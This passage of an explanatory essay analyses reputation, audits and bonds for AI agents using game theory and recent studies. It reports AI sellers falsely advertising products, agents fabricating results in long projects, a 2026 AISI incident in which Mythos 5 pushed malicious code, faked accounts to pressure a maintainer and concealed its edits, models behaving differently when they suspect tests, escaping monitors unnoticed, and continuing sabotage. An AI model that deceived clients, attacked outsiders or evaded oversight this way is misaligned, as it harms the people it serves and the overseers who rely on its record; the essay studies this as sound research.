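| This is the last round, and its reputation will then disappear | 100% |
| Past fraud has ruined its ratings, and it can start again with a clean record | 63.4% |
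| The market has just opened, and buyers can't see any history | 43.4% |
| It could cut its prices to gain a high rating quickly | 23.2% |
| Bad ratings will take time to appear | 16.2% |

The first result is less alarming than it looks because, in a last round, passing off low quality as high earns 6 instead of 4 and doesn't reduce later profits, so a seller told to maximise profit should do it. The result shows that GPT-4o can reason about a last round when someone describes one, but not that it was already planning for one. The re-entry question told sellers that they had committed fraud, whether or not they had. The question about cutting prices described something the market didn't allow.

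The sellers' behavior is better evidence. They falsely advertised 26.2% of the units they listed, and re-entered the market 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. In a second set of runs, 13% of the units sold were falsely advertised. In a third, where sellers could message each other and read bad news about fees, competitors or debts, the figure was about 2%. The rate varies so much between sets of runs that it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o would cheat in a real market.

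It's also unclear whether sellers exploited the end of the game as their answers suggested. Lei and colleagues found that sellers' written reasoning about false listings focused more on deception in rounds 8 to 10. But in the second set of runs, sellers produced 48 low-quality units in the first round, including those listed honestly and those listed falsely, and only 10 to 13 in each later round, with no surge at the end.

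A bad reputation also didn't reduce these sellers' sales. The buyers had more than twice as much money as they needed and bought every unit on offer, including those from sellers with bad ratings. A seller could therefore have cheated on every unit from the first round, and if all ten had done so, together they would have earned 5,400 per run. In the second set of runs they earned 1,234, less than the 1,600 they could have made by honestly selling only high-quality units. They had read in the instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and this may have discouraged them from cheating even though it wasn't true. The experiment therefore shows how sellers behave when they are told that ratings might affect sales but buyers never act on the ratings.

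Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a warrant to a product, a stake the seller loses if a buyer successfully challenges a false claim. The stake was 8 for high-quality claims, enough to turn the profit of 6 into a loss of 2. False sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and buyers' total gain nearly doubled. Warrants also cut false sales to zero when sellers had read about rising fees and to 1.0 when they had read about debts. When sellers had read about a price war, false sales fell only from 9.8 to 8.0.

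The reported profits imply that no buyer collected a stake in the main comparison, because the 14 remaining false units earned sellers 84 in total, the full 6 each. Sellers could also have kept cheating without attaching warrants, because buyers would have bought those products anyway. The warrants must therefore have worked mostly through how GPT-4o interpreted the rules, and a model that reasoned more carefully about its incentives might have ignored them.

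Human sellers also behave worse before they leave. Lei and colleagues report that Cabral and Hortaçsu found in 2010 that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. This feedback reflects real customers' experiences rather than answers to a hypothetical question. In the running example, a 44% rise would take the failure rate from 10% to 14.4%, the same rate as if a careful agent began cutting corners on about one night in seven. But some sellers may have left because their feedback was getting worse, so the rise may not all come from sellers exploiting their reputations before leaving.

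### Deception during a long project

One false listing is enough to cheat a buyer in the market, but an agent working on a long project can also mislead its client gradually. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 14 linked tasks for a fictional start-up, from estimating its market size to planning its launch. A second language model supervised the work, giving feedback on up to three attempts at each task and keeping a trust score between −1 and 1, starting at 0. Random events added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money unless a report arrived within two weeks.

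Afterwards, a third model read the whole history and judged which interactions were deceptive. Across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, the share of deceptive interactions ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early version of DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o's was 64%. Most of the deception consisted of making things up, while withholding information and giving evasive answers were less common. Models that deceived less often didn't always deceive less severely. Claude Sonnet 4's deceptive interactions had an average severity of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which deceived slightly more often.

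The supervisor trusted the more deceptive models less, and its trust in DeepSeek V3 fell below −0.75. A patient deceiver aims to build trust, but these agents lost it as they went along. The supervisor was also less satisfied with these agents' work, so its distrust may partly reflect poor quality. An agent that has to analyse a market without any data may also invent plausible numbers, as language models often do, without intending to mislead.

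Some deception developed over several steps. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to say which round a cited document came from. The agent kept getting this wrong, and eventually claimed to have understood the requirement while still citing incorrectly. Xu and colleagues call this kind of escalation a "chain of deception" and argue that short tests miss it.

A comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests that short tests miss only a little deception. Their auditing model found 7.1% more deceptive interactions when it was given the whole history than when it was given only the step after each event. At most an eighth of those extra cases were omissions or misrepresentations that came several turns later. Xu and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o deceived 29% of the time on an existing short benchmark, less than half its rate in their project. But the two tests used different tasks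 and different definitions of deception, so length may not explain the gap.

### Does knowing who is untrustworthy help?

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether agents can identify an untrustworthy partner and whether they benefit from knowing. Five agents negotiate a project with five open issues, such as its budget and location, and a deal passes if four agents accept it. One agent wants every negotiation to fail but has to hide this behind plausible objections. The same agents play 20 games and, after each one, give every other agent a trust score between 0 and 1. They carry only these scores into the next game.

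The researchers focused on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method. Guessing would have given 25%. Gemini did best when it chose its own criteria, while Grok did best with a fixed list of measures. The most dependable method predates language models. It has agents count only good and bad observations, and a formula turns the counts into a score.

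But knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself help. When agents received their scores without advice on how to use them, they did not reach significantly more deals than agents without scores. Between 47% and 65% of their negotiations failed, even though every game had a deal that would have satisfied all four honest agents and could have passed without the saboteur's vote. Some agents trusted the proposer but rejected an acceptable deal to hold out for a better one. Others assumed that a deal would fail because the saboteur would vote against it.

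Giving Grok agents scores and advice on how to use them raised agreement by 12 percentage points in one setting and 23 in another, compared with giving them no scores. Gemini gained up to 16 points in the second setting but showed no significant gain in the first. The advice helped only when the scores were informative. Agreement mostly fell when every score was fixed at 0.5, and it didn't change significantly when the scores were random. In the second setting, the researchers also gave Grok agents the advice together with scores that other Grok agents had formed without it. This prevented at least 30% to 47% of the failures, so the scores contained useful information that agents weren't using.

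Similarly, a client might notice that an agent is unreliable but go on treating it much as before. The agent would then lose little by cheating, however accurate its reputation was.

The saboteur was easy to identify because it obstructed deals from the first game, which gave it a record unlike any other player's. A saboteur that cooperated until the last game would have left no such record. Sarker and colleagues gave the saboteur its goal, so their results also don't show whether an agent would adopt such a goal on its own.

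### The AISI incident

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The agents were attempting cybersecurity challenges on a simulated network, but had access to the real internet. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the internet, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

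*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed and caused no harm. The journalist Heath Callahan reports that when others began to scrutinise the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

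Economists expect an opportunist with a bad reputation to edit its record or start again under a new name. But Mythos 5 tried to use trust it had not earned, by inventing people to vouch for its code within a single task.

The conditions also made misconduct more likely. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and had misconfigured the challenges so that they had no apparent solution. AISI said the lack of an apparent solution pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. It also said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people.

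The model seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test, which is a possible excuse for its behavior. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that the website hosting the project was probably real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the excuse that Mythos 5 believed nobody real was involved by recreating the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, so that belief can't fully explain them.

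Järviniemi and colleagues also used 100 varied scenarios to measure how often models attack people unconnected with their task. Mythos 5 did so especially often, but models from other companies produced similar results. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Does good conduct in tests predict good conduct elsewhere?

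Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, but they also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In an earlier assessment of other incidents, Anthropic suggested that changes to its training had reduced biased reasoning in its models. Better training and awareness of the test could both have contributed to the drop.

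AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the same research found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

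The 96% figure alone doesn't show that the tests are misleading, because that depends on how often the model also suspects a test during real work. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves on 10% of tasks when it doesn't.

1. In tests, it suspects nothing 4% of the time, so it misbehaves on 0.4% of tasks.
2. If it is just as suspicious during real work, it misbehaves on 0.4% of real tasks too, and the tests predict its conduct correctly.
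3. If it suspects a test during only 20% of real tasks, it misbehaves on 8% of them, which is 20 times the rate in tests.

An evaluator who ran 100 such tests would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misconduct. Running more tests would measure the 0.4% rate more precisely but would not reveal the 8% rate. Bostrom's objection to testing an AI in confinement also applies here.

Bad conduct in a test is harder to dismiss, because a model can be wrong to think that nothing is at stake. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and attacked real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A test can still exaggerate the danger if the model misbehaves only because it thinks nothing is at stake.

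Clients may also find it harder to see what agents do during real work. Monitoring systems usually use another language model to read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In one experiment, AISI asked models to try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. When a version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards made an attempt, it succeeded unnoticed 45% of the time, according to 凤凰网, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and it made the other attempts on request, so the 45% figure measures ability rather than inclination. In the delegation game, this means q is rising, because more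 misconduct produces no bad signal.

### Has any agent waited?

None of these studies found an agent that built a good record over many real jobs and then used it against a client. The agents they caught were opportunistic, misbehaving within the task or short game at hand. GPT-4o sellers lied about some of their products when lying paid more, consulting agents invented results under pressure, and Mythos 5 attacked outsiders when it couldn't solve its task. Nothing suggests that these agents had behaved well earlier in order to misbehave later.

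The largest search for serious incidents could find an agent that had broken into a system, but not one that was still doing good work while it waited to exploit its reputation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that showed them. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told, wrongly, that they had no internet access.

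AISI has tested a small part of such a betrayal by placing models partway through an act of sabotage. In results from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution in interpreting these figures, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. The results are evidence that some models will occasionally continue a betrayal, but not that any would start one or spend months preparing it.

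An agent waiting to exploit its reputation has a record that looks honest, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no agent would do this. A direct experiment would let agents earn greater access through good work, vary how much they could gain by abusing that access, and run long enough for waiting to be worthwhile. The agents would also have to believe that the work was real.

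## Can a reputation attach to an AI agent at all?

Such an experiment would need the same agent to stay in place for months, and the reputation models require similar continuity. They assume that whoever holds a name chooses how to act under it and loses future work if clients dislike the results. Even the models in which an agent's type can change assume this.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation doesn't fit language-model agents. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and stored memory, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the agent's name. Its apparent character comes largely from its instructions, so editing a few lines can change its conduct. Losing a client doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and others can erase or falsify the agent's notes. Copies are also nearly free, so an operator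 can delete a punished agent and start an identical one in seconds.

Hu and colleagues describe several ways to exploit reputation systems for AI agents. An operator can put a different model behind a well-rated name or drop a badly rated name for a new one. A fraudster can clone a trusted agent and alter the copy. An agent can also build a good record by doing thousands of small jobs in a few hours, then use that record to commit one large fraud.

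### Eight preconditions

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that a reputation system needs, and argue that agents undermine all of them. The usual remedy is to penalise the operator instead, but they expect this to get harder over three stages. In the first, today's hosted services, the operator is identifiable. In the second, long chains of delegation, the person who takes the blame may have had little control over what happened. In the third, nobody is in charge of the agent, because another agent created it or its owner abandoned it while it was still running. The table applies these stages to each condition.

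| Condition | Known operator | Long chain of delegation | Nobody in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rated party lasts | The operator does | Client may not know who did the work | Only the name or account does |
| Past conduct predicts future conduct | Until the set-up changes | Until any link changes | Until the set-up changes, with nobody to report it |
| The same parties meet again | Yes, through the operator | Often only the first link | Only if the agent keeps its name |
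| Both sides remember | Yes, the operator keeps records | Each link has part of the record | Clients do, but the agent may not |
| Others can observe conduct | Through noisy results | Through the final result only | Through noisy results |
| Penalties matter | Yes, through lost income | They may hit the wrong party | Only if the agent acts to protect its income |
| New identities are costly | A new company is, a new agent name isn't | Not for the cheapest link | No |
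| Others learn from penalties | Other operators can | Only if the blame is clear | Only if other agents hear of them and respond |

When an agent has a known operator, most of the conditions hold for the operator, even where they fail for the agent. In a long chain, the main problems are identifying who caused a result and penalizing the right party. When nobody is in charge, whether the conditions hold depends almost entirely on how the agent is set up.

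The objection's sixth condition is stricter than game theory requires. Hu and colleagues hold that whoever receives a penalty must feel it as a loss, as people do when they are excluded. But the threat of losing access works in the delegation game if the agent's choice tonight depends on what it expects to lose later. An agent can read in its instructions that it will lose access if its results are bad, and plan accordingly, without ever having been penalized. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and in the experiments on repeated games the answer depended heavily on the prompt. An agent with fixed weights can't learn from a penalty that neither its memory nor its operator records.

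### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives a precise theory of the seventh condition, costly identities. It models a large population whose members play the prisoner's dilemma with a random partner each round. After every round, some members leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record attached to a partner's name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

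Their payoffs are the ones used here minus 1, so the example can keep the familiar numbers. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round.

1. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can defect in every round and take a new name each time. It then gets 3 a round instead of 2, so cooperation collapses.
2. To prevent this, starting again has to be costly. Defecting gains a player 1 now, and the player has a 90% chance of still being there next round. Being a newcomer must therefore lower its payoff by at least 1/0.9 = 1.11.
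3. Established players can impose this loss by defecting against newcomers 58% of the time, while newcomers cooperate with them. Newcomers then average 0.95 in their first round and established players 2.06.
4. The average over the whole population is 1.95, compared with 2 if nobody could change names.

Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". The loss grows with turnover, so a market where operators constantly launch and retire agents would lose more. If a quarter of players leave each round, the average falls to 1.86.

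If players never defected by accident, they could avoid this by trusting newcomers unless someone defected in the previous round, since nobody has a reason to change names when nobody has defected. But if 1,000 players each defect by accident 1% of the time, about ten do so each round on average, and newcomers are almost always under suspicion. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional errors, no equilibrium does significantly better than making newcomers pay dues.

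The same problem arises with the invoice agent. At δ = 0.9, eight nights of limited access after each bad result keep it careful, but it can escape them by changing its name if new agents get full access at once. Clients therefore have to limit every new agent's access for its first eight nights, which reduces an honest newcomer's expected payoff from 1.66 to 1.28 a night.

A fee for each new name would also discourage cheats, but a fee high enough to deter a rich operator might exclude a poor one. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one permanent pseudonym per marketplace. Cryptography can keep the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to apply the limit to each operator rather than each agent, because an operator can make any number of agents.

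### One party, many names

A cheat benefits even more from new names if it can use many at once, in what is called a Sybil attack. Douceur shows in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

An agent's operator can use the extra names to post fake reviews. Suppose an agent that cuts corners gets acceptable results 60% of the time, and its operator adds nine fake favourable reviews for every real one. Its record then shows 96% acceptable results. A careful agent with no fake reviews shows 90%, so clients who rely on these records will choose the agent that cuts corners.

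*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that no single party controls. The first draft appeared in August 2025, and the system began operating on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. By October, blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

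A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. The owner can edit the file and transfer the identity to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores clients' scores, with optional labels and a link to further details, such as proof of payment. Clients can revoke their feedback, and anyone can append a response to it.
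- The validation registry stores requests for an independent check of an agent's work, and the checker's verdict on a scale from 0 to 100.

These records can show that a certain account posted a certain score for a certain agent number, but not that the reviewer hired the agent or that two reviewers are different people. According to the draft's security notes, Sybil attacks remain possible, and the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. The registration file also has no required field for the model or its instructions, so an operator can replace both and keep the record, as Hu and colleagues point out.

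Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of registered agents had a valid file and at least one working address. About 99% of reviews included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. The draft required agents to authorise reviewers in advance, but the version in use lets any account post a review, except accounts belonging to the agent's owner or operator. The validation registry was not yet in use on any of the three blockchains.

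The researchers traced where reviewers' accounts had first received money and flagged those that shared an original funder. The flagged accounts made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A common funder suggests that one party controls the accounts but doesn't prove it. Without the flagged accounts' reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no valid ratings left.

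Manipulating a score is also very cheap. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one extra top rating, costing between a quarter of a cent and six cents, would lift the typical agent's score above 90 out of 100. The system accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting what fake identities can gain instead of detecting them. In their system, each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts certain others, and a payment goes through only if a path of such limits connects the payer to the recipient. Suppose honest agents have extended limits totalling 20 to a fraudster's identities. The fraudster can add 10,000 more identities that vouch for one another, but honest agents never have more than 20 at risk at once. Bad feedback permanently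 uses up part of a limit. The system contains losses but doesn't show who is honest, and it needs some trustworthy agents to start from. Limits can grow as payments go well, so a patient deceiver can raise them by doing good work.

### The developer's reputation

The main reply to Hu and colleagues is that the lasting player is the developer or operator, which keeps its records, earns money from the agent's work and can't copy itself. They accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's hosted services, but expect long delegation chains and ownerless agents to become more common. They also reject the comparison with companies, which have reputations but no bodies, because a company's reputation matters to people who can lose money or jobs. An AI developer's reputation also matters to such people, so this argument counts against giving ownerless agents reputations but not against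 relying on a developer's.

A developer's reputation can also work better than an agent's, because it reflects the behavior of many copies at once. *Firm reputation and horizontal integration* (Cai and Obara, 2009) studies a firm that serves several separate markets where customers see only noisy signs of quality. A larger firm has more to lose, and its average result is more informative because luck partly cancels out across markets. But a larger firm can also choose to cheat in just a few of its markets, which is harder to notice.

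Suppose a developer in the delegation game runs 100 copies of the invoice agent each night for 100 one-time clients, and every client can see all the results. Honest copies produce ten unacceptable results a night on average.

1. Clients treat 18 or more unacceptable results in one night as a sign of cheating. If all the copies work carefully and their luck is independent, this happens on 1% of nights.
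2. If one copy cuts corners, the developer gains 1 and the chance rises only from 1.00% to 1.29%.
3. To deter this, failing the test must cost the developer 1/0.0029, or about 341, in later payoffs.
4. At δ = 0.9, permanently losing full access for all 100 copies would cost about 870. Clients can therefore deter cheating by holding a public lottery after each failed test and imposing this penalty 39% of the time.
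5. Honest bad luck then costs 1% of 341, or 3.4 a night, which is 0.034 per copy.

The developer earns 1.97 a night per copy, compared with at most 1.67 for an agent that clients judge on its own. Cutting corners in more copies is even less profitable, because the chance of failing the test rises faster than the gain. Collective punishment works here, though it was a poor way to discipline a team of separate agents, because a single player decides for all the copies and bears the whole loss.

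Cai and Obara find that merging helps most when firms couldn't sustain a good reputation alone, for example because customers seldom return. They suggest this is one reason chains are common among hotels and car rental firms.

Pooling records also exposes rare cheating sooner. If an agent does one task a night and cuts corners on 2% of them, detecting this from its record alone takes about 41 years, but 100 identical copies produce as much evidence in 150 nights. Clients also learn about faults that other clients find. However, pooling doesn't help detect a deceptive model that works as carefully as an honest one while it waits to cheat.

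### What the copies share

These advantages depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose all 100 fail together on one night in ten, perhaps because an update makes them misread a common invoice format. The developer then fails the test on 10% of nights instead of 1%, and 100 results are no more informative than one. The clients' average losses are the same, but they all come on the same nights, when no client can turn to another copy for help.

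Hiring agents from different companies may not avoid this. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it listed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

A shared reputation also changes when betrayal is profitable. At δ = 0.99, a single agent that loses its client's trust loses 99 in future payoffs, so betraying the client for 150 is profitable. Now suppose a single decision-maker controls 100 copies, and one betrayal makes all of them lose their clients' trust. Betraying one client for 150 then loses 9,900 in future payoffs, so it is no longer profitable. But if all 100 copies betray their clients on the same night, they gain 15,000 and still lose 9,900, so simultaneous betrayal remains profitable.

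That decision-maker need not be the developer. Copies of a deceptive model might pursue a common goal that their developer doesn't know about, and could act together without communicating if they all responded to the same event. The developer has a reason to test and monitor the model if it fears losing income, but that fear doesn't change the model's goals.

### When nobody knows whose model acted

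A developer's reputation also depends on others knowing which model was behind an action. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when they don't. In its theoretical model, a few AI providers each advise many clients, who meet at random to play the same game. Each provider tries to maximise its clients' total payoff. Everyone can see how clients act, but not who advised them.

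A provider that advises both sides of a game may favour cooperation even in a single round. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, if a provider advises 90% of players, its clients mostly play each other, so it does best to have them all cooperate. A rival that advises the other 10% has its clients defect. The large provider's clients average 1.8 and the small one's 2.8, so a larger market share is a disadvantage in this game.

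In repeated play, a provider can change its advice to a few clients and let others take the blame. Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a planner, a burglar and a driver who, when questioned after a heist, each name one of the others as responsible. If each is named once, all three go free. If two name the same person, that person pays a fine and the other two get a reward. Three providers each advise 80% of the people in one role and 10% in each of the other two. They have settled on advising planners to name burglars, burglars to name drivers and drivers to name planners. If 1% of burglars start naming the planner, everyone can see that a provider has deviated, but it could be any of the three, because each advises at least 10% of burglars.

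The solution is a strategy in which the providers take turns being under review.

1. The provider under review usually follows the agreed pattern. At random times that only it knows, in say 5% of rounds, it runs a test by telling all its clients in each role to take one randomly chosen action.
2. Suppose the provider under review advises 10% of burglars. A test can make at most 10% of burglars name the planner. If 11% do so, another provider must have deviated as well. This clears the provider under review, and the next one takes its place.
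3. A cheating provider can't avoid such overlaps, because it doesn't know when the others will run their tests. If it cheats often enough to gain much, the review soon moves on until it reaches the cheat.
4. Nobody else is deviating, so nothing clears the cheat once it is under review. The others count the rounds that depart from the pattern. If these exceed three times the expected share of tests, or 15% of rounds here, they punish the provider for a fixed period.
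5. A provider can still cheat below that limit, but making the tests rarer and the reviews longer keeps the gain as small as desired.

Shaki and colleagues use this construction to prove a folk theorem for sufficiently patient providers. The equilibrium is approximate, since a provider may still gain slightly by deviating. As in other folk theorems, cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes.

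The proof assumes that everyone knows each provider's share of clients in each role, or at least how likely different shares are. It also assumes that clients always follow advice and never switch providers, and that only one provider deviates at a time. Everyone sees clients' actions exactly, in a population so large that an extra 1% can't be chance, but not who gave the advice. If providers saw only noisy results, as the invoice client does, chance could clear a guilty provider or make an honest one look guilty. Providers would then need wider margins and longer reviews, leaving more room for small-scale cheating. A reliable public record of which model advised each client would make the tests unnecessary, but ERC-8004 doesn't require one.

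## Which arrangements help when monitoring is poor?

When one-time clients judge the invoice agent on each night's result, a careful agent loses 0.33 a night to bad luck, and if q rises to 0.8, clients can't trust it at all. Both figures apply when clients learn each result at once, lost access is the only penalty, and nobody looks at the work itself. A client or a marketplace can change each of these conditions.

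### Reviewing several results together

Suppose a marketplace publishes results every second morning, two nights at a time, and clients penalize the agent only if both results are unacceptable.

1. A careful agent gets two unacceptable results with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
2. If it cuts corners on one of the two nights, the probability is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, an increase of 0.03.
3. Cutting corners gains the agent 1, so the penalty has to be at least 1/0.03 = 33.3, compared with 3.3 for a nightly review.
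4. A careful agent loses 0.01 × 33.3 = 0.33 per block on average, which is 1/6 a night instead of 1/3.

A careful agent still loses 0.33 to the penalty each time clients review its work, but one review now deters cheating on two nights. Abreu and colleagues identified this benefit of delay in repeated partnerships. Longer blocks reduce the loss further but require much larger penalties. In the next table, clients penalize the agent only if every result in the block is bad, and the largest penalty they can impose is permanent loss of full access.

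| Nights per review | Careful agent's loss per night | Penalty needed | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 33 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 333 | 0.997 |

The agent must not learn the first result before it does the second night's work. If it knows the first result was acceptable, it can't be penalized in that block, so it cuts corners on the second night. This happens in 90% of blocks, so the agent works carefully on only about 55% of nights. It similarly exploited the rule of waiting for two bad results in a row.

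This is a serious restriction for AI agents, which can often check their own output. The invoice agent, for example, can see whether the accounts balance. Pooled review suits results the agent can't predict, such as a customer's later complaint or a test the marketplace keeps secret.

The advantage of reviewing in blocks also depends on bad luck being independent from night to night. If difficult invoices come in runs, a careful agent might get two bad results in 5% of two-night blocks instead of 1%. A penalty of 33.3 would then reduce its payoff by an average of 0.83 a night, a larger loss than under nightly review.

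### Bonds

Limiting access is a wasteful punishment because it hurts both the client and the agent. A client that limits access for eight nights after every bad result averages only 2.1 a night, even with an agent that never abuses its trust.

A bond avoids this. The agent, or the operator behind it, deposits an amount B before each job and forfeits it if the result is unacceptable. To deter cheating, B, like any other penalty for a bad result, must be at least the gain from cheating divided by p − q, which is 1/0.3 = 3.33.

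A careful agent still forfeits the bond one night in ten, which costs it 0.33 a night on average. If nobody received the money, the waste would be the same as before. But if the client receives it, the client gains what the agent loses and can raise the agent's fee by 0.33. The agent then averages 2 a night and the client 3, as under perfect monitoring.

Bonds also work when the agent expects no more jobs from the client, because a bond gives it the same reason to be careful however many jobs are left. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, no amount of patience lets one-time clients trust the agent, but a bond of 4 does.

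Someone has to decide when the agent has forfeited its bond. If the client judges the result, it can earn 3.33 by rejecting good work. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity would remove that incentive, but the two sides would again jointly lose 0.33 a night. Otherwise they need a grader that neither side controls. The contracts that did so well in CoopEval avoided the problem because everyone could see what the players had done. In the simulated GPT-4o market, a seller lost the stake behind its warrant only after a successful challenge.

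Bonds also have to be larger when cheating is harder to see. To deter cheating that gains it 1, the agent has to deposit 10 at q = 0.8 and 100 at q = 0.89. With the larger deposit, the extra fee would be 10 a night, five times what the agent earns from the work itself. A rich operator could afford this, but a poor, honest one might not be able to.

### Random audits

An audit examines the work and not just the result. Someone might read the log of every file the agent opened and every payment it matched. If the client audits a share a of nights and the penalty for cheating is F, cheating that gains the agent g doesn't pay when

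a × F ≥ g.

An accurate audit never penalizes a careful agent, so an agent that is caught cutting corners and permanently loses access gives up the full value of future access, which is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. Auditing about 11% of nights is enough to deter ordinary corner-cutting at δ = 0.9, and about 1% at δ = 0.99. The client should choose which nights to audit after the agent has finished, because an agent that can tell in advance which nights will be audited will be careful only on those nights.

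Audits can be wrong too. Suppose an audit catches 80% of careless work but wrongly fails 5% of careful work. A failed audit is 16 times as likely after careless work as after careful work, so the earlier formula gives a loss of 1/(16 − 1) = 0.067 a night for a careful agent. The loss is the same however often the client audits, because rarer audits need proportionally larger penalties. This loss is a fifth of what the agent loses when clients judge it by results.

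Clients must also be willing to keep auditing when each audit costs them something. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models an adviser and a client who each have a reputation. The adviser may be committed to honesty, and the client may be committed to auditing every time. Everyone sees whether the client audits, but only an audit reveals the adviser's conduct.

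In equilibrium, the client audits when it has little confidence in the adviser, and the adviser deceives only when it thinks the client is unlikely to be vigilant. Audits become rarer as the adviser passes more of them, and detected deceptions cluster after bursts of auditing. A public probation of limited length can deter deception as effectively as ending the relationship.

In a simplified case, the audit rate that just deters the adviser is (1 − δ)/δ, which again gives 11% at δ = 0.9. (The paper's condition subtracts a term that isn't in its equation for the adviser's payoff, but the formula follows without that term.) The calculation assumes that an adviser who passes an audit can expect to deceive a trusting client forever. That is the most any adviser could gain, so no lower audit rate could work.

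Lukyanov also allows for noisy checks and for audits that the public doesn't always hear about. More accurate checks and more frequent disclosure both tend to narrow the range of circumstances in which the adviser deceives. But disclosure looks unusually important in this model because the committed client audits every time, so a single public decision not to audit proves that a client isn't committed. A real client, though, could audit one night in nine and still be known for keeping to that rate.

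A client can reasonably audit an agent less as its record improves if the possible gain from cheating stays the same. If the client also responds to the better record by assigning more valuable work, the agent has more to gain from cheating while being audited less. At δ = 0.99, auditing 1% of tasks deters cheating that gains 1, but deterring cheating that gains 50 requires a 51% chance of an audit on that task.

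### A penalty based on complaints

An online marketplace may be unable to audit at all, because only the seller knows whether a jacket is waterproof. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation and tested it on four language models that write product listings. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

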